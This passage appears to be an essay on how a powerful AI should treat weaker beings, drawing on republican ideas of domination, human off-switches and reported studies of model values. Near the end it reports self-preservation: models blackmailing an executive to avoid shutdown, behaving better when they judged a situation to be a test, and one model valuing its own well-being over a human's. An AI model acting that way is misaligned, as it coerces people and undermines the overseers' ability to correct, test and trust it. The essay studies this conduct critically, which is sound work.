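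In the last memoir, a council tries to work out what ants would want if they understood everything humans understand. It decides that some of them would like to travel at nearly the speed of light, so they could watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that the council's question has an answer, because ants that could understand the choice would be very different creatures. This is also a serious problem for Yudkowsky's and Moret's proposals. If the council gave up and maximised the ants' pleasure, it would be acting on its own view of what is good for them.

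The comparison may exaggerate the gap between humans and a superintelligence, because humans can ask questions and learn from the answers. Conitzer thinks people might be able to understand almost anything with enough help, but he sees no reason to be confident of this. Quantum physics is a century old, and people still have little intuitive grasp of it. He leaves out the possibility that the AI could enhance human minds.

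What weaker beings could become affects how a stronger agent should treat them, but it isn't the basis of their moral standing. Beings that can learn may eventually be able to judge how well the agent has served them, and to correct it. An agent that wants to serve them well therefore has a reason to teach them, and to avoid irreversible choices until they can understand what is at stake. Ants will never be able to make such judgments, but an agent could still do a lot for them without knowing what they would think about things beyond their understanding. For example, a fungus that kills a colony is plainly bad for it.

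### The kind master

The political philosopher Philip Pettit would object to nearly all these proposals, however well the AI understood the people it served. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that people are unfree if someone else has the power to interfere in their lives at will, even if that person never uses it. A slave with a kind master may do as he likes, but only because his master lets him. He has to keep his master happy and has no remedy if he fails. Pettit calls this domination, and humans who lived under a caring and unstoppable superintelligence would be subject to it too.

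A defender of the proposals could reply that a human master is dangerous because he may change his mind, whereas an AI's values might never change. The slave would then have no need to flatter it. This would resolve the worry about safety if anyone could be certain of the AI's values, but not Pettit's complaint about the relationship, because people would still be free only with the AI's permission. People disagree about how much that matters if the permission is certain to last, but nobody can be certain of that today.

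Republican philosophers conclude that good values are not enough and that people also need limits they can enforce. With present AI, these might include an off-switch, outside inspection, and courts that hear complaints. Animals, infants and people with severe impairments can't bring a complaint, so someone else would need the authority to do it for them. If AIs turned out to be persons, they could make Pettit's objection too, since Microsoft's ranking would leave them permanently under someone else's control.

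In *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017), the philosopher Thomas Simpson objects that no set of limits removes domination completely. The people who enforce the limits could always join forces against someone, so everyone still depends on the goodwill of others. This is a good reason to think of domination as a matter of degree. Suppose people are in danger only if five guardians all turn bad, and each has a 10 per cent chance of doing so. If the guardians are independent, the chance that all five turn bad is one in 100,000. If they are copies of the same AI, it may be close to one in ten. Dividing power among many AIs therefore protects the weak only if the AIs don't have the same faults.

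### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, AI company leaders argued publicly about whether humans should ever hand decisions over to a superintelligence. Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees expected humanity to do this and thought that in many cases it should. Axios also cited earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about letting AI make life-critical decisions. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI argued for keeping humans in charge, though neither named Anthropic.

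Anthropic responded that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. In Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Amodei said it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wants AI to remain subject to democratic processes, and he distinguished an AI that governs society from one that carries out a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

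Amodei's distinction is clear for a car, but many important decisions fall in between. An AI that sets interest rates or decides which patients get treatment first is carrying out a task, but if AIs did enough of these tasks, they would be governing. One test, suggested by Pettit's objection, is whether people could take the decision back. Passengers can stop using driverless cars, but a country might be unable to dismiss an AI that ran its army. Anthropic had made a similar point in its January 2026 constitution, urging extreme caution about giving AIs power that people could not later withdraw.

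### How present models choose

The online critic of Bostrom's cosmic host also tested how far a written constitution changes a model's choices. He had AI delegates with different philosophical outlooks debate and amend a simple constitution, clause by clause. Another model combined their amendments into two versions, one assuming a 10 per cent chance that a cosmic host and its norms exist, and the other a 90 per cent chance. As he expected, the 90 per cent version gave much less weight to human welfare.

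He then gave the constitutions to several models, along with 30 moral dilemmas based on science fiction, fantasy and indigenous stories. In each dilemma, a model could favour human welfare, the reduction of suffering or the presumed wishes of the cosmic host. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 generally chose to reduce suffering, while Anthropic's Opus 4.5 strongly favoured human welfare. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the easiest to steer, and chose the host's presumed wishes more often under the 90 per cent constitution.

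Steerability could help or harm weaker beings, because a model that readily follows whatever text it gets may protect them or stop protecting them depending on how good its constitution is. Opus 4.5 would be safer for humans in this respect, but perhaps not for anyone else. The experiment was small, and newer models have since replaced all three that were tested. Their training data may also have included similar stories, and a long document placed before a dilemma may affect their answers without changing what they value. The critic planned to test them next in a text-based game, where they would have to act.

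In *Speciesism in AI* (2025), Monika Jotautaitė and colleagues found that AI models recognised statements that discriminated against animals but rarely condemned them. When the models had to choose, they saved one human over several animals more often than people did. But they showed no preference for the human when the human and the animal had equal mental abilities, and they tended to choose the animal when it was more capable. Humans would fare badly if a superintelligence kept this pattern, because they would be the less capable party.

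Models can also favour AI. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, then calculated the values that best explained their choices. GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Its answers had no consequences for it, so they may show only which words it was most likely to produce in reply to an odd question.

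A model's answers to written dilemmas are a weak guide to how it will act. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave models control of a fictional company's email, which revealed that an executive planned to shut them down. Many tried to blackmail him. Claude Opus 4 did so in 55 per cent of the runs in which it described the situation as real, compared with 7 per cent of those in which it described it as a test. If a model behaves better when it treats a situation as a test, its answers to an obvious moral dilemma may make it look kinder than it is.

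A model's stated choices about weaker beings are more useful as a warning than as reassurance. If the model openly ranks some beings too low, its developers have something to investigate, and conflicting answers show that its values are not yet settled. A promise to protect the weak is much less informative, because developers can't safely test what the model would do if nobody could stop it.
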